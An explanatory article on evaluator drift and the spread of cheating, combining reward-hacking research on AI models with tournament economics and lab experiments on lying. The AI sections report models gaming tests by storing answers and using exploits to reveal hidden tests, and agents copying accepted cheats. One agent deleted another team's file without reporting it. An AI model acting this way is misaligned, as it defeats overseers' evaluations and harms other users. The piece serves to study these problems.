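# How evaluators drift when a competing process is rewarded for cutting corners

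## What does it mean for an evaluator to drift?

Evaluator drift is a lasting change in the standard an evaluator applies while the stated standard stays the same. An evaluator is a person, firm or AI model that judges work against a stated standard, such as a teacher who marks essays, an auditor who signs off a company's accounts, or a program that grades code. Drift can make an evaluator stricter or more lenient, but leniency gets more attention because someone usually profits from it. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers have each studied what happens to an evaluator, or to an honest worker, when a competitor is rewarded for cutting corners.

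Suppose a company hires two coders and pays each of them 100 dollars for every function that a reviewer approves. The written standard is that the function must work. Each job comes with five example tests, which the coders can read, and the reviewer approves any function that passes them. One job calls for a function that converts dates between formats. The careful coder writes code that handles any date. The fast coder writes code that stores the right answers for the five dates in the tests and returns nonsense for any other date. Both functions pass, but the careful coder finishes three jobs a week while the fast coder finishes nine.

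The fast coder is gaming, which means raising a score without doing what the score should measure. In AI training, the usual name for this is reward hacking. The company also tolerates the gaming, meaning that its scheme rewards it at least some of the time. Gaming counts as tolerated even when nobody approves of it, as long as the reviewer misses it or punishes it so lightly that the coder still gains.

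The company pays each coder an absolute reward, which depends only on that coder's own measured result. A single bonus for whoever finished more functions would be a relative reward, because it would depend on how each coder's result compared with other people's.

The fast coder might sincerely believe that passing the tests was the job. According to NIST, the US standards agency, this makes no difference for measurement. Its guidance from late 2025 defines cheating on AI evaluations by the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, instead counts actions that the rules forbid or that fall outside the task. The two definitions overlap heavily, but a trick that nobody thought to rule out is a clearer case of cheating under NIST's definition.

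### Drift, and two things that resemble it

Suppose that in January the company's reviewer reads the code as well as running the tests, and rejects the stored answers. If by June the reviewer approves the same code under the same written standard, the reviewer has drifted. The change has to last, so one careless approval would not count. The reviewer described so far has not drifted, because that reviewer approves the stored answers in week one and would still approve them in week fifty.

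An evaluator whose standard stays fixed can still be fooled into verdicts as bad as those of one that has drifted. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had run on the same setup. For instance, it packed exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard practice, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours. METR does not consider either number a robust measurement, but an evaluator who missed the cheating would have produced an estimate more than twenty times larger without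 any change in its standard.

An evaluator who was corrupt from the start can also be mistaken for one who has drifted. A reviewer who takes a cut of the fast coder's pay from the first day applies the same bad standard throughout.

Educational testing has a practical check, called trend scoring, that can distinguish drift from being fooled or crooked. A testing organisation has old responses scored again and compares the new scores with the originals. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) aims to improve this method. A reviewer could likewise be given January's submissions again in June. If functions that failed in January now pass, the reviewer has drifted. A fooled or crooked reviewer will repeat the old verdicts. Explaining the trick distinguishes these two, because the fooled reviewer will then start rejecting submissions that use it.

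The check can mislead if the essays are poorly chosen. Scores are noisy, so if the organisation re-marks mostly low-scoring essays, some will have scored low by bad luck, and their new scores will be higher on average even if no marker has become more lenient. Donoghue and Sgammato give example tables in which the choice of essays decides whether the markers appear more lenient, stricter or unchanged. They recommend taking each original score level separately and comparing the later scores with a second set that other markers gave on the first occasion. They add that the same problem arises when an automated scoring engine replaces a human, or a new version of an engine replaces an old one. This matters for AI graders because a routine software update can change their standard within hours.

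### Reward, policy and the hackable proxy

The fast coder works out the trick by thinking about it, but an AI model can arrive at the same trick through training alone. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The model's current tendencies to choose particular actions are called its policy. If stored answers turn up by chance and score well, training makes them more common, whether or not the model intends anything.

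The number is nearly always a stand-in, or proxy, for something harder to measure. Passing unit tests is a proxy for working code, as Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, puts it, just as user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation. The formal account of when a proxy can mislead comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. (A workshop version of the same work, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, has "gaming" in its title and "ungameable" for "unhackable".) Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under the true reward, and J₂(π) for what it can expect under the proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

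J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, so ties do not count. On the single date-conversion job, each coder gets one approval, so they tie on the proxy and the comparison proves nothing. Over a week, the proxy favors the fast coder, who gets nine approvals but delivers no working functions, while the true reward favors the careful coder, who gets three approvals and delivers three working functions.

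A proxy can leave out some of what the owner values and still be unhackable, meaning that a plan that scores higher is never worse for the owner. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns reward for only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. If it earns reward for only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner values the first plan at 1 and the second at 2. Roughly, the proxy is unhackable only if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room it includes.

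That reassurance no longer holds once the robot can choose among its actions with any probabilities. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and two such sums will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is the same for every policy. So over the full range of policies, practically every proxy is hackable. This result is about what could happen, and Skalse and colleagues say explicitly that they assume nothing about the path training takes. But they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

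Under a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, fewer proxies count as hackable. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than that reference policy. This is probably closer to what people worry about in practice, which is that training leaves them with something worse than they had before.

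### How common gaming is now

Gaming by the most capable AI models is common in 2026, though its frequency varies enormously between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a safety-testing firm, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. One agent, told to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report. The uncertainty in these rates is wide (for Claude Opus 5.5 the estimate is 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%), but not wide enough to explain the difference between the lowest and highest.

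*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports similar results from the UK institute, AISI. All five frontier models in AISI's cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat. AISI found no clear trend with capability and suspects that the details of training matter more. When asked afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time.

These are rates of attempted or detected gaming, much of which went unrewarded. METR marks cheating as failure, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. Tolerated gaming is gaming that gets past such checks, which makes it harder to count.

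### How one corner-cutter changes the others

The careful coder is also an evaluator in a small way, deciding whether each function is good enough before handing it in. So the fast coder can change two standards, the reviewer's and the careful coder's. This might happen in four ways.

The fast coder can put pressure on the careful coder by taking their prizes, but only when rewards are relative. If each coder's pay depends only on their own work, the fast coder's nine approvals don't reduce the careful coder's pay, but if the two compete for a single bonus, the careful coder loses it every time. Comparisons between AI models have the same structure. NIST points out that a task with a loophole in effect penalises the models that keep to the intent of the instructions. A careful coder who gives in for this reason may still know what good code looks like, and might go back to writing it if the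 bonus went away.

**Taking the evaluator's clients.** Let the coders choose their reviewer, and let each reviewer earn a fee per function. A reviewer who reads the code will lose the fast coder to one who only runs the tests. The coders can be on absolute pay throughout. What has become relative is the reviewers' income, which now depends on how lenient each is compared with the other. (A lone reviewer with a fee for each approval also has a motive to be lenient, but no rival is needed for that.)

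**What looks normal can shift** even if nobody loses anything. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the case of the two coders. AI agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, where work that passed the visible tests was labelled as accepted. The agents were not competing for prizes. Of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

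Some of the copying surely happened because the cheat taught agents how to pass a test that honest code could not pass. But permission seems to matter too, because when Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the label, to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another run, an AI reviewer did the labelling and held its standard, approving only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers who saw them cheated anyway.

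Not every model shows this effect, and it is sometimes smaller. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) ran a randomised test across 60 mixed teams and found that 60.0% of agents cheated alongside a silent peer, 65.0% alongside an honest one and 71.7% alongside a deviant one. The high baseline left less room for cheating to increase, and the peer spoke up only after every agent had already run the tests once. Some agents did describe cheating as "the team norm".

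It is less clear whether such a shift lasts long enough to count as drift. The agents in Vaid's study had fixed weights, so nothing they saw could retrain them. In one experiment, agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Among those whose first record had shown an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect did not last beyond the conversation.

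An evaluator can drift when the feedback it learns from changes. Suppose the reviewer is a model, and the company periodically retrains it on functions that passed and drew no complaints. The fast coder supplies three times as many of those as the careful coder, so the reviewer gradually learns to recognise stored answers as good work. This change stays in its weights. Rogero describes a similar but harmless case at OpenAI, where a grader meant to encourage a "Nerdy" persona happened to give higher scores to mentions of goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, their outputs were used to train newer models, and the habit spread. The feedback loop at OpenAI changed the models being graded, whereas the company's would change the reviewer.

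Learned feedback does not in principle require relative reward, but many training methods compare each attempt's score with a baseline drawn from the model's other attempts. The difference between the score and the baseline is called the advantage. A gamed attempt that scores well can raise the baseline and make an honest attempt look worse than average, even if nobody designed the training as a competition.

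## When does a rival's cheating make honesty too costly?

Economists model pay based on relative results as a rank-order tournament, a contest in which prizes depend on the order of finish and not on the margin. Lazear and Rosen (1981) introduced the model in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, where players choose only how hard to work. Later economists also let players cheat. In the simplest case, a rival's cheating costs an honest player money but doesn't make cheating more tempting, so cheating spreads only if the contest has some further feature.

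### Prizes and effort

Suppose two workers each produce an output q = μ + ε. Here μ stands for the skill or effort a worker puts in, and ε for luck, which follows the same distribution for both. The worker with the higher output receives W₁ and the other receives W₂. Let G(d) be the chance that a worker who is ahead by d in effort also finishes ahead once luck has played its part. Each worker adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it adds to the expected prize. Both face the same problem, so they choose the same effort, at which

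C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) g(0).

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, g(0) is the rate at which the chance of winning rises as a worker pulls ahead from a tie.

Effort depends only on the spread between the prizes, so raising both by the same amount attracts more entrants but makes nobody work harder. If workers don't mind risk, the right spread produces exactly as much effort as paying for each unit of output. An employer may prefer prizes because finding out who did better is often cheaper than measuring by how much. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president. The prospect of the higher salary kept all the vice-presidents working, even though the new president's skills didn't triple that day.

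### Adding a way to cheat

Much of the later theory is about doping in sport, and Preston and Szymanski discussed cheating in sporting contests as early as 2003. The simplest way to model cheating is to let a player add a fixed amount x to their score. *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* (2010), by Stowe and Gilpatric, does this and places the decision to cheat in the last stage of the contest, after the players have chosen their effort levels.

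In the example of the two coders, suppose the company now pays a weekly bonus of 100 dollars to whichever of them scores higher. Luck affects the scores because some weeks' jobs are harder than others. Storing the test answers raises a coder's score by half the standard deviation of the difference that luck makes between the two scores, which helps but doesn't guarantee a win. If the company catches a coder storing answers, the coder pays a fine of 100 dollars, but the result stands.

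Against an honest rival, cheating raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 69%. With luck that follows a normal distribution, the extra chance is worth 19.1 dollars. The expected fine is 100 dollars times the detection probability, which is the chance that the company catches one act of gaming. So cheating pays whenever that probability is below about 19%. For any prize spread S and fine F, the threshold is

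S × [G(x) − ½] / F.

(Reinforcement learning has a similar threshold, with a penalty in the score taking the place of the fine.)

Doubling the spread of prizes doubles both the reward for honest effort and the gain from cheating. An employer who uses a large bonus to motivate people therefore also has to pay for more policing. *Doping in Sport and Competition Design* reaches a similar conclusion for athletes, whose incentive to dope grows with the spread of prizes and the number of competitions in a season, and shrinks as drug tests improve.

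More accurate scoring can make the problem worse. If the company halves the luck in the scores but gets no better at spotting stored answers, the same trick is worth a full standard deviation, which raises the chance of winning to 84% and the gain to 34.1 dollars. This is why people in an evenly matched contest may have a strong incentive to cheat even when cheating adds very little to their output, as Evans, Gilpatric and colleagues (2006) point out in *Managerial incentives for compliance with environmental information disclosure programs*.

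Under absolute pay, the gain from cheating depends only on how much extra output the cheat can report. Dutcher, Glätzle-Rützler and Ryvkin (2016), in *Don't hate the player, hate the game*, compare absolute pay with a contest in a model where people report their own output. Absolute pay gives a fixed rate per unit. The contest gives a higher rate to whoever reports more and a lower rate to the loser, and the two rates average out to the fixed one. Under both schemes, a lie earns money for the extra units reported, but in the contest it also improves the chance of getting the higher rate on every unit. The model therefore predicts more lying in the contest on average. It also predicts that less able people will lie more than more able people in the contest, but that ability will make no difference under the fixed rate.

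### The same temptation either way

Now let the rival cheat. With a detection probability of 10%, the expected fine is 10 dollars, and a coder can expect the following from the bonus after fines:

| | Rival is honest | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Coder is honest | 50.0 | 30.9 |
| Coder cheats | 59.1 | 40.0 |

The rival's cheating costs the honest coder 19.1 dollars, but the coder gains the same 9.1 dollars by switching to cheating whether or not the rival cheats. Cheating turns a tie into a lead against an honest rival, which raises the chance of winning by G(x) − ½, and a deficit into a tie against a cheating one, which raises it by ½ − G(−x). If luck is symmetric, G(−x) equals 1 − G(x), so the two gains are equal.

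This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each coder earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but when both cheat, each gets 40 dollars instead of the 50 they could have had. A coder who cares only about money would have cheated against an honest rival too, so this isn't contagion. A coder who turned down 9.1 dollars to stay honest last week would be turning down the same amount this week, so if that coder now cheats, something other than the price of honesty has changed. Perhaps the rival's success showed the coder how to cheat, or made cheating seem permitted, as it apparently did for some agents in Vaid's experiments.

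### What happens to the forfeited prize

Few real contests let a known cheat keep the prize. Disqualification makes cheating riskier, but it also makes each player's temptation to cheat depend on what the other player does. Whether a rival's cheating raises or lowers that temptation depends on what happens to the forfeited prize. The table gives the detection probability below which cheating pays in the coders' contest, with the fine kept at 100 dollars.

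| Penalty | Rival is honest | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Fine only | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Fine and disqualification, nobody gets the forfeited prize | 11.3% | 12.8% |
| Fine and disqualification, prize can pass to the other player, separate audits | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| Fine and disqualification, prize can pass to the other player, joint audits | 11.3% | 8.7% |

When nobody gets the forfeited prize, a rival's cheating slightly strengthens a coder's incentive to cheat, because a coder who is caught gives up a 69% chance of winning against an honest rival but only a 50% chance against a cheat. At a detection probability of 12%, cheating against an honest rival lowers a coder's expected earnings from 50 dollars to 48.8, while cheating against a cheat raises them from 30.9 to 32. Under the same rules, then, two honest coders would both stay honest and two cheats would both keep cheating.

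Curry and Mongrain (2007), in *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments*, identified this possibility of more than one stable outcome. They found that giving first prize to the best performer who didn't cheat makes the problem smaller and reduces the monitoring needed to keep everyone honest, because an honest player can then gain from a rival's disqualification.

How much an honest player can gain depends on how the audits are run. In a joint audit, which economists call a correlated one, the organiser checks everybody or nobody. An honest player facing a cheat is certain to win if there is an audit. A player who has also cheated can't profit from the rival's removal, because the same audit removes them both. With separate audits, one cheat might escape while the other is caught, and so win by default. Gilpatric (2011), in *Cheating in contests*, found that joint audits deter cheating more effectively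 than separate ones in a two-player tournament. Stowe and Gilpatric found the same when one player starts with an advantage.

So with joint audits and a prize that changes hands, a rival's cheating is a reason to stay honest. Evans and colleagues work this out for three players who face disqualification but no fine. In their numbers, cheating raises a player's chance of finishing first from a third to 56%. If audits happen more than 41% of the time nobody should cheat, and if they happen less than 16% of the time everybody should. In between, players should cheat with some probability, and anyone who comes to think the others are cheating more than that does better to stop. (When 96 students played this game, more frequent audits did reduce cheating, but by less than the theory predicts.)

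Curry and Mongrain also recommend checking winners more than losers, and giving prizes to people who don't come first. In the coders' contest, auditing each coder separately takes about 23 audits per hundred contests to deter cheating against an honest rival. Auditing only the winner takes about 14, because a cheat has the most to lose after winning.

A second prize reduces the gain from winning, and it means a cheat who loses still has a prize to forfeit if caught. If the company splits the 100 dollars into prizes of 70 and 30, the threshold against an honest rival drops from 11.3% to about 4.9%. But the spread between the prizes drops from 100 dollars to 40, so by Lazear and Rosen's formula the reward for honest effort falls by the same 60%.

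Permitting a little misconduct might even help. *Why Zero Tolerance Of Misconduct Is Undesirable In Contests*, by Gilpatric and Reiser (2017), finds that zero tolerance doesn't always produce the least misconduct in a two-player tournament. A more generous limit reduces misconduct when the temptation is strong and increases it when the temptation is weak, so an organiser who doesn't know how strong the temptation is can't be sure which effect to expect.

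### Unequal players and tired ones

When one coder is ahead, the temptation to cheat also depends on whether the other coder cheats. Under the rule with only a fine, if one coder has a head start equal to half a standard deviation of the luck, cheating is worth 15 dollars to the leader when the follower is honest and 19.1 dollars when the follower cheats. It is worth more in the second case because the follower's cheating brings the contest back to a near tie, where a small edge matters most. For the follower, the figures are reversed. If the expected fine is 17 dollars, the leader wants to cheat only when the follower does, and the follower wants to cheat only when the leader doesn't. No pair of choices is stable, so each coder has to be unpredictable.

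Berentsen (2002) found in *The Economics of Doping* that when athletes have unequal prospects, the favourite is more likely to take drugs than the underdog, yet in some cases is less likely to win than if neither could dope. In Stowe and Gilpatric's model, the leader has more incentive to cheat when audits are rare, and the follower has more when they are common. When a leader cheats to protect a lead, one player's gaming does provoke another's, though the effect runs only one way.

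A rival's cheating can also make cheating less attractive when contestants adjust their effort. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) models two contestants who see whether the other has cheated and then decide how hard to work. They divide the prize in proportion to their effort, and cheating makes each unit of effort count for more. If it makes effort count double, cheating is worth 19.4% of the prize money against an honest rival and 13.9% against a cheating one, after allowing for the cost of effort. Both contestants work less when the contest is uneven, so a lone cheat gets most of the prize with less effort. If both cheat, the contest is even again and each has to work hard for half the prize.

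### How cheating becomes contagious

Suppose many coders now compete in random pairs, with the original fine and no disqualification. They dislike cheating, but they dislike it less when others do it. Let the expected fine be 10 dollars and let the moral cost, in dollars, be 15 times the share of coders who are honest. Writing h for that share, the net gain from cheating is

19.1 − 10 − 15h.

A coder loses 5.9 dollars by cheating if everyone else is honest, but gains 9.1 dollars if everyone else cheats, so universal honesty and universal cheating are both stable. Cheating becomes the better choice when h falls below about 0.61, meaning that more than about 39% of coders cheat. If 30% cheat, they will tend to return to honest work, but if 45% cheat, the rest will tend to join them.

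Preventing cheating takes a much smaller fine than reversing it. An expected fine just above 4.1 dollars is enough to keep an honest group honest, because the full moral cost of 15 also deters cheating. Once everyone cheats, the moral cost is zero, so the expected fine must exceed 19.1 dollars to restore honesty. With a fine of 100, that means raising detection from about 4% to about 19%. If a company stopped checking for a few months, returning to its old rate of checking might no longer work. This would be drift in the full sense, because the coders would keep applying the lower standard after its cause had gone.

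The coder's moral cost of 15 dollars is invented. Real people differ, so a real group might shift to cheating gradually, while the group in this example switches all at once. But the assumption that cheating feels less bad when others cheat is plausible. Participants in contests run by Dutcher and colleagues lied more when they believed that others were lying.

Cheating can also spread when a company can't pursue every case. Suppose there are 100 coders, every cheat arouses suspicion, and the company has time to pursue only ten cases. If ten coders cheat, it catches all of them. If 50 cheat, it catches a fifth, which is just enough to make cheating unprofitable. Once 53 cheat, the chance of being caught falls below 19% and cheating pays, even for coders with no moral feelings about it. This happens only if the company is limited in how many cheats it can pursue. If it instead audits a random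 tenth of all coders, each cheat faces a 10% risk however many others there are.

Some contests eliminate the lowest scorers. Suppose the bottom fifth of a large group of coders lose their jobs, and the same trick is available to all of them. If everybody else is honest, cheating raises a coder's chance of keeping the job from 80% to 94%, a gain of 14 percentage points. If everybody else cheats, the cut-off rises, and cheating raises that chance from 55% to 80%, a gain of 25 points. If keeping the job is worth 100 dollars and the expected fine is 19 dollars, cheating pays only when the others cheat.

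A contest that rewards only the top fifth has the opposite effect. Cheating gains 25 points when the others are honest and 14 when they all cheat. People are therefore more tempted to cheat first when there are a few large prizes, and more tempted to follow other cheaters when the weakest few are threatened. Shermer's account of professional cycling in *The Doping Dilemma* is closer to the second case. Once a rider thinks that everyone else is doping, the rider must either dope or leave the sport.

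Elimination can raise the share of cheats even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose a group starts with equal numbers of honest coders and cheats, who compete in random pairs, and a newcomer who copies one of the winners replaces each loser. If the company catches nobody, cheats make up 60% of the group after one round, 69% after two and 77% after three. Anyone who measured only the group's average standard would see it fall and might conclude that honest coders had lowered their standards, although those who remained were as honest as before.

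### Does competition between firms spread misconduct?

Andrei Shleifer's 2004 essay *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* suggests another reason why a rival's cheating might lead others to cheat. As Thanassoulis (2023) summarises the argument in *Competition and Misconduct*, ethical behaviour may be what economists call a normal good, something people buy more of as their income rises. Competition reduces profits, so managers can afford less of it. In the coders' contest, the 19.1 dollars that the honest coder loses to a cheating rival would then matter after all, because honesty would cost the same but the coder would be poorer and might no longer be willing to pay for it.

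Thanassoulis doubts that richer people are more ethical, and builds a model in which competition sometimes increases misconduct and sometimes removes it. Firms first set prices and attract customers. Each firm then decides privately how much extra profit, y, to take from each customer through misconduct, for instance by selling insurance that the customer doesn't need. A higher y makes conviction more likely, and a convicted firm loses a share of its profits. Managers also dislike the harm they do, in proportion to its total size. Solving the manager's problem gives

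y = ½ × [(1 − ωα)/(φδ) − m],

or zero if this is negative. The margin m is the price minus the cost of serving a customer. Each dollar of misconduct does α dollars of harm, to which the manager gives weight ω. The chance of conviction is φy, and δ is the share of profit that a conviction takes.

The number of customers cancels out of the formula because a firm that loses half its customers to a new competitor gains half as much from misconduct, does half as much harm and risks half as much profit. A higher margin does reduce misconduct, because it leaves the firm with more profit for the regulator to confiscate. With Thanassoulis's illustrative values (α = 5, ω = 0.15, φ = 0.6 and δ = 1), misconduct per customer is about 0.21 when the margin is zero, about 0.11 when it is 0.2, and zero once it passes 0.42.

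The effect of competition depends on how firms respond. In a mass market, where customers see the products as similar, a new entrant makes every firm cut prices. Margins fall, and once the number of firms passes a threshold, misconduct appears and grows. In a niche market, firms respond to entry by charging more to the customers who particularly value their product. This raises margins, and misconduct disappears once there are enough firms. Customers who foresee misconduct also restrain it, because they distrust a low price. If the share of such customers multiplied by α is 2 or more, the model predicts no misconduct in either market.

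Under both accounts, squeezed margins lead to misconduct in a mass market, but the two imply different remedies. Suppose the regulator replaced the confiscation of profits with a fixed fine for each customer harmed. In Thanassoulis's basic model, margins would then stop affecting misconduct, because the penalty would no longer shrink with them. If Shleifer is right, poorer managers would still be more willing to cheat. It is harder to tell the two accounts apart in the niche market, because a firm there earns more per customer but has fewer customers, so its total profit may still fall.

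Managers also recoil from some kinds of misconduct whatever the scale. Thanassoulis treats this aversion as a fixed deterrent, the same size however much misconduct the manager commits. He suggests money laundering as an example, and mis-selling as an example of the calculating kind, though both are guesses. With many small firms, none has enough to gain to overcome the aversion, and the market stays clean whether it is mass or niche. With a moderate number of firms, the same market can be clean or crooked. Prices and margins stay high if all firms are honest, so each has a lot to lose. If all are cheating, prices are low and there is less to confiscate, so each firm has little reason to stop.

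Real scandals have occurred at very different levels of competition. Thousands of British firms were active in the market where mis-selling of payment protection insurance was widespread, while a panel of 7 to 18 banks set Libor, the interest rate at the centre of another scandal. The model can accommodate both, which is reassuring but makes it harder to test, since someone has to decide in advance which markets are niches and which temptations cause revulsion.

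If professional ethics training turns a calculation about harm into an instinctive refusal to break a rule, it should help most in mass markets with many small firms, such as independent financial advice. Among a few large firms it may do harm, because the refusal depends on how much each firm stands to gain, and the training can make it possible for them all to end up cheating.

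## Do people cheat more when their competitors can?

The simplest tournament model predicts that a rival's cheating won't make an honest player more tempted to cheat. In *Competition, Information, and the Erosion of Morals*, Benistant, Galeotti and Villeval (2022) tested a similar prediction on people by controlling who could lie. They found more lying in a tournament than under absolute pay, but only when both players could lie.

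### An opponent who can't lie

The researchers recruited 356 people in Lyon, most of them students, and put them in pairs. Each person rolled a die inside a sealed cup 24 times and typed in the results, which nobody could check. The die had three equally likely colours, worth 0, 1 and 2 points, so honest players would average 1 point per roll. Under a piece rate, each point earned €0.18 regardless of what the other person reported. In the tournament, whoever reported more points earned €0.36 per point and the other earned nothing. In a one-sided version of the tournament, a computer accurately reported one player's rolls, and both players knew that only the player reporting their own rolls could lie.

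Some pairs saw each other's reports after every roll and some only at the end. The working-paper version, *The Distinct Impact of Information and Incentives on Cheating* (2021), gives the average report per roll and, in brackets here, the share of people who claimed the best colour all 24 times:

| | Reports shown at the end | Reports shown after every roll |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 1.22 (4.8%) | 1.34 (1.4%) |
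| Tournament, both can lie | 1.55 (27.3%) | 1.51 (10.2%) |
| Tournament, opponent can't lie | 1.32 (6.9%) | 1.32 (9.7%) |

An honest player can expect 24 points over 24 rolls. When both players could lie and saw the reports only at the end, they claimed about 37 on average. Players whose opponents couldn't lie claimed about 32, which was not significantly more than people claimed under the piece rate. The figures for tournaments where only one player could lie come from just 60 people, because the other half of the participants in those sessions couldn't lie. When the researchers adjusted for sex, age and attitude to risk, the gap between the two kinds of tournament remained significant only for players who saw the reports at the end.

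Benistant and colleagues think the extra lying comes mostly from the fear of losing an unfair contest. A good part of it might also come from players needing a bigger lie to beat an opponent who cheats. Luck moves an honest total by about 4 points in either direction, so someone who adds 8 points to an honest score will beat an honest opponent roughly nine times in ten. The same lie will usually lose to an opponent who claims 37. The simple tournament model leaves this out because its players can cheat only by a fixed amount.

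Dato, Feess and Nieken (2024), in *Lying in competitive environments*, cite two earlier experiments that varied whether an opponent could lie, one by Dannenberg and Khachatryan and one of their own. Neither found a significant difference in how much people lied. In Dato, Feess and Nieken's experiment, a lie was worth the same amount of money whatever the opponent could do, so the simple model predicts no difference. Dannenberg and Khachatryan's result is harder to explain this way, because in their contests an opponent's lies did change what a player stood to gain.

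### Learning that others lie

Under the piece rate, people in Lyon lied more when they saw the other person's reports after every roll. Their pay didn't depend on those reports, so this looks like imitation. But the effect is fragile, since the only sign of it after the same statistical adjustments was a slight drop in reports of the worst colour.

In the tournament, live reports didn't significantly change the average. Benistant and colleagues suspected that tournament players already expected their opponents to lie, whereas people on the piece rate were surprised. They ran a follow-up with 102 new people, who guessed before each roll how others had reported. At first, people on the piece rate underestimated by 19% how often others claimed the best colour, while tournament players overestimated it by 4%. This fits the explanation, but the follow-up didn't reproduce the main result. The average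 report was 1.46 under the piece rate and 1.55 in the tournament, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Perhaps being asked about other people's reports encouraged people on the piece rate to lie.

The average in the tournament held steady, but players behaved differently when they could see each other's reports. The typical spread between the two totals in a pair fell from 8.0 points to 2.9, and far fewer people lied as much as they could. Claims of the best colour became more frequent as the game went on. Players seem to have matched each other, with some lying more to keep up and others stopping when they had done enough to win.

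Outside contests, the effect of learning about other people's cheating varies a lot. In the studies that Benistant and colleagues review, Rauhut found that people lied more after learning they had underestimated others' lying, and less after learning they had overestimated it. Lefebvre and co-authors found that examples of tax evasion increased evasion, but examples of honest taxpayers didn't reduce it. Fortin and co-authors found no imitation of tax evaders.

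Charroin and co-authors found that only people who already cheated when alone responded to their peers' dishonesty. That would be a problem for the tipping model, in which honest people start cheating because others do. If bad examples affect only people who already cheat, total cheating can rise while the number of cheaters stays the same.

### Money or the wish to win?

A tournament usually adds a rival and also changes how much a lie is worth. Dato and colleagues designed an online experiment that kept the financial gain from lying the same. Each participant rolled a die in private and reported "high" for a 5 or 6 and "low" for anything else. In the contest, a high report beat a low one, and a random draw settled ties. The winner received £1.20 and the loser £0.20. Reporting high therefore raised the chance of winning by 50 percentage points, whatever the opponent reported.

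Other participants faced the same prizes and the same gain from lying, but a random draw replaced the opponent. Some played alone, and others were paired with a passive bystander who received whichever prize the player didn't.

Suppose that lying has a moral cost c, that the larger prize is worth Δu more to a player than the smaller one, and that winning is worth an extra w in itself. Let φ be the weight a player gives to the other person's welfare compared with their own. In the model, a player who rolled low will lie if c is below

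- Δu/2 when playing alone,
- (1 − φ)Δu/2 with a bystander,
- (1 − φ)(Δu + w)/2 in the contest.

The contest adds the pleasure of winning, but it also means that lying harms the other player. If the difference in prizes is worth £1 to each player and winning is worth another 25p, the contest encourages more lying than playing alone only if φ is below 0.2.

In the experiment, 57.4% of people reported a high roll in the contest, 53.9% when alone and 49.6% with a bystander. Since about a third of people would actually roll high, an estimated 36%, 31% and 24% of those who rolled low lied about it. The gap between the contest and the bystander version was borderline significant (p = 0.073, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time). Dato and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024, using an earlier contestant's report in place of the random draw, and found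 that 61.8% reported a high roll in the contest and 52.6% with a bystander (p = 0.040).

They attribute this gap to a desire to win. However, the bystander, unlike a contestant, also couldn't lie, so lying to beat a contestant might feel fairer. Two findings count against the fairness explanation. A separate group rated lying as about equally inappropriate in all the versions, and lying stayed low in the 2024 bystander version even though the report that players had to beat might have been a lie.

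The gap between the contest and playing alone was not significant, so competition may add little lying overall when the money is equal. (This comparison is a bit shaky because the researchers departed from their registered plan by dropping people who twice failed a comprehension question, which removed 15% of those playing alone but only 6% of contestants.) The larger gaps in other experiments are therefore probably due in part to the stakes. In experiments that Dato and colleagues review, a contest with a €50 prize among four people produced more cheating overall than a piece rate, but a contest with one prize among six people did not.

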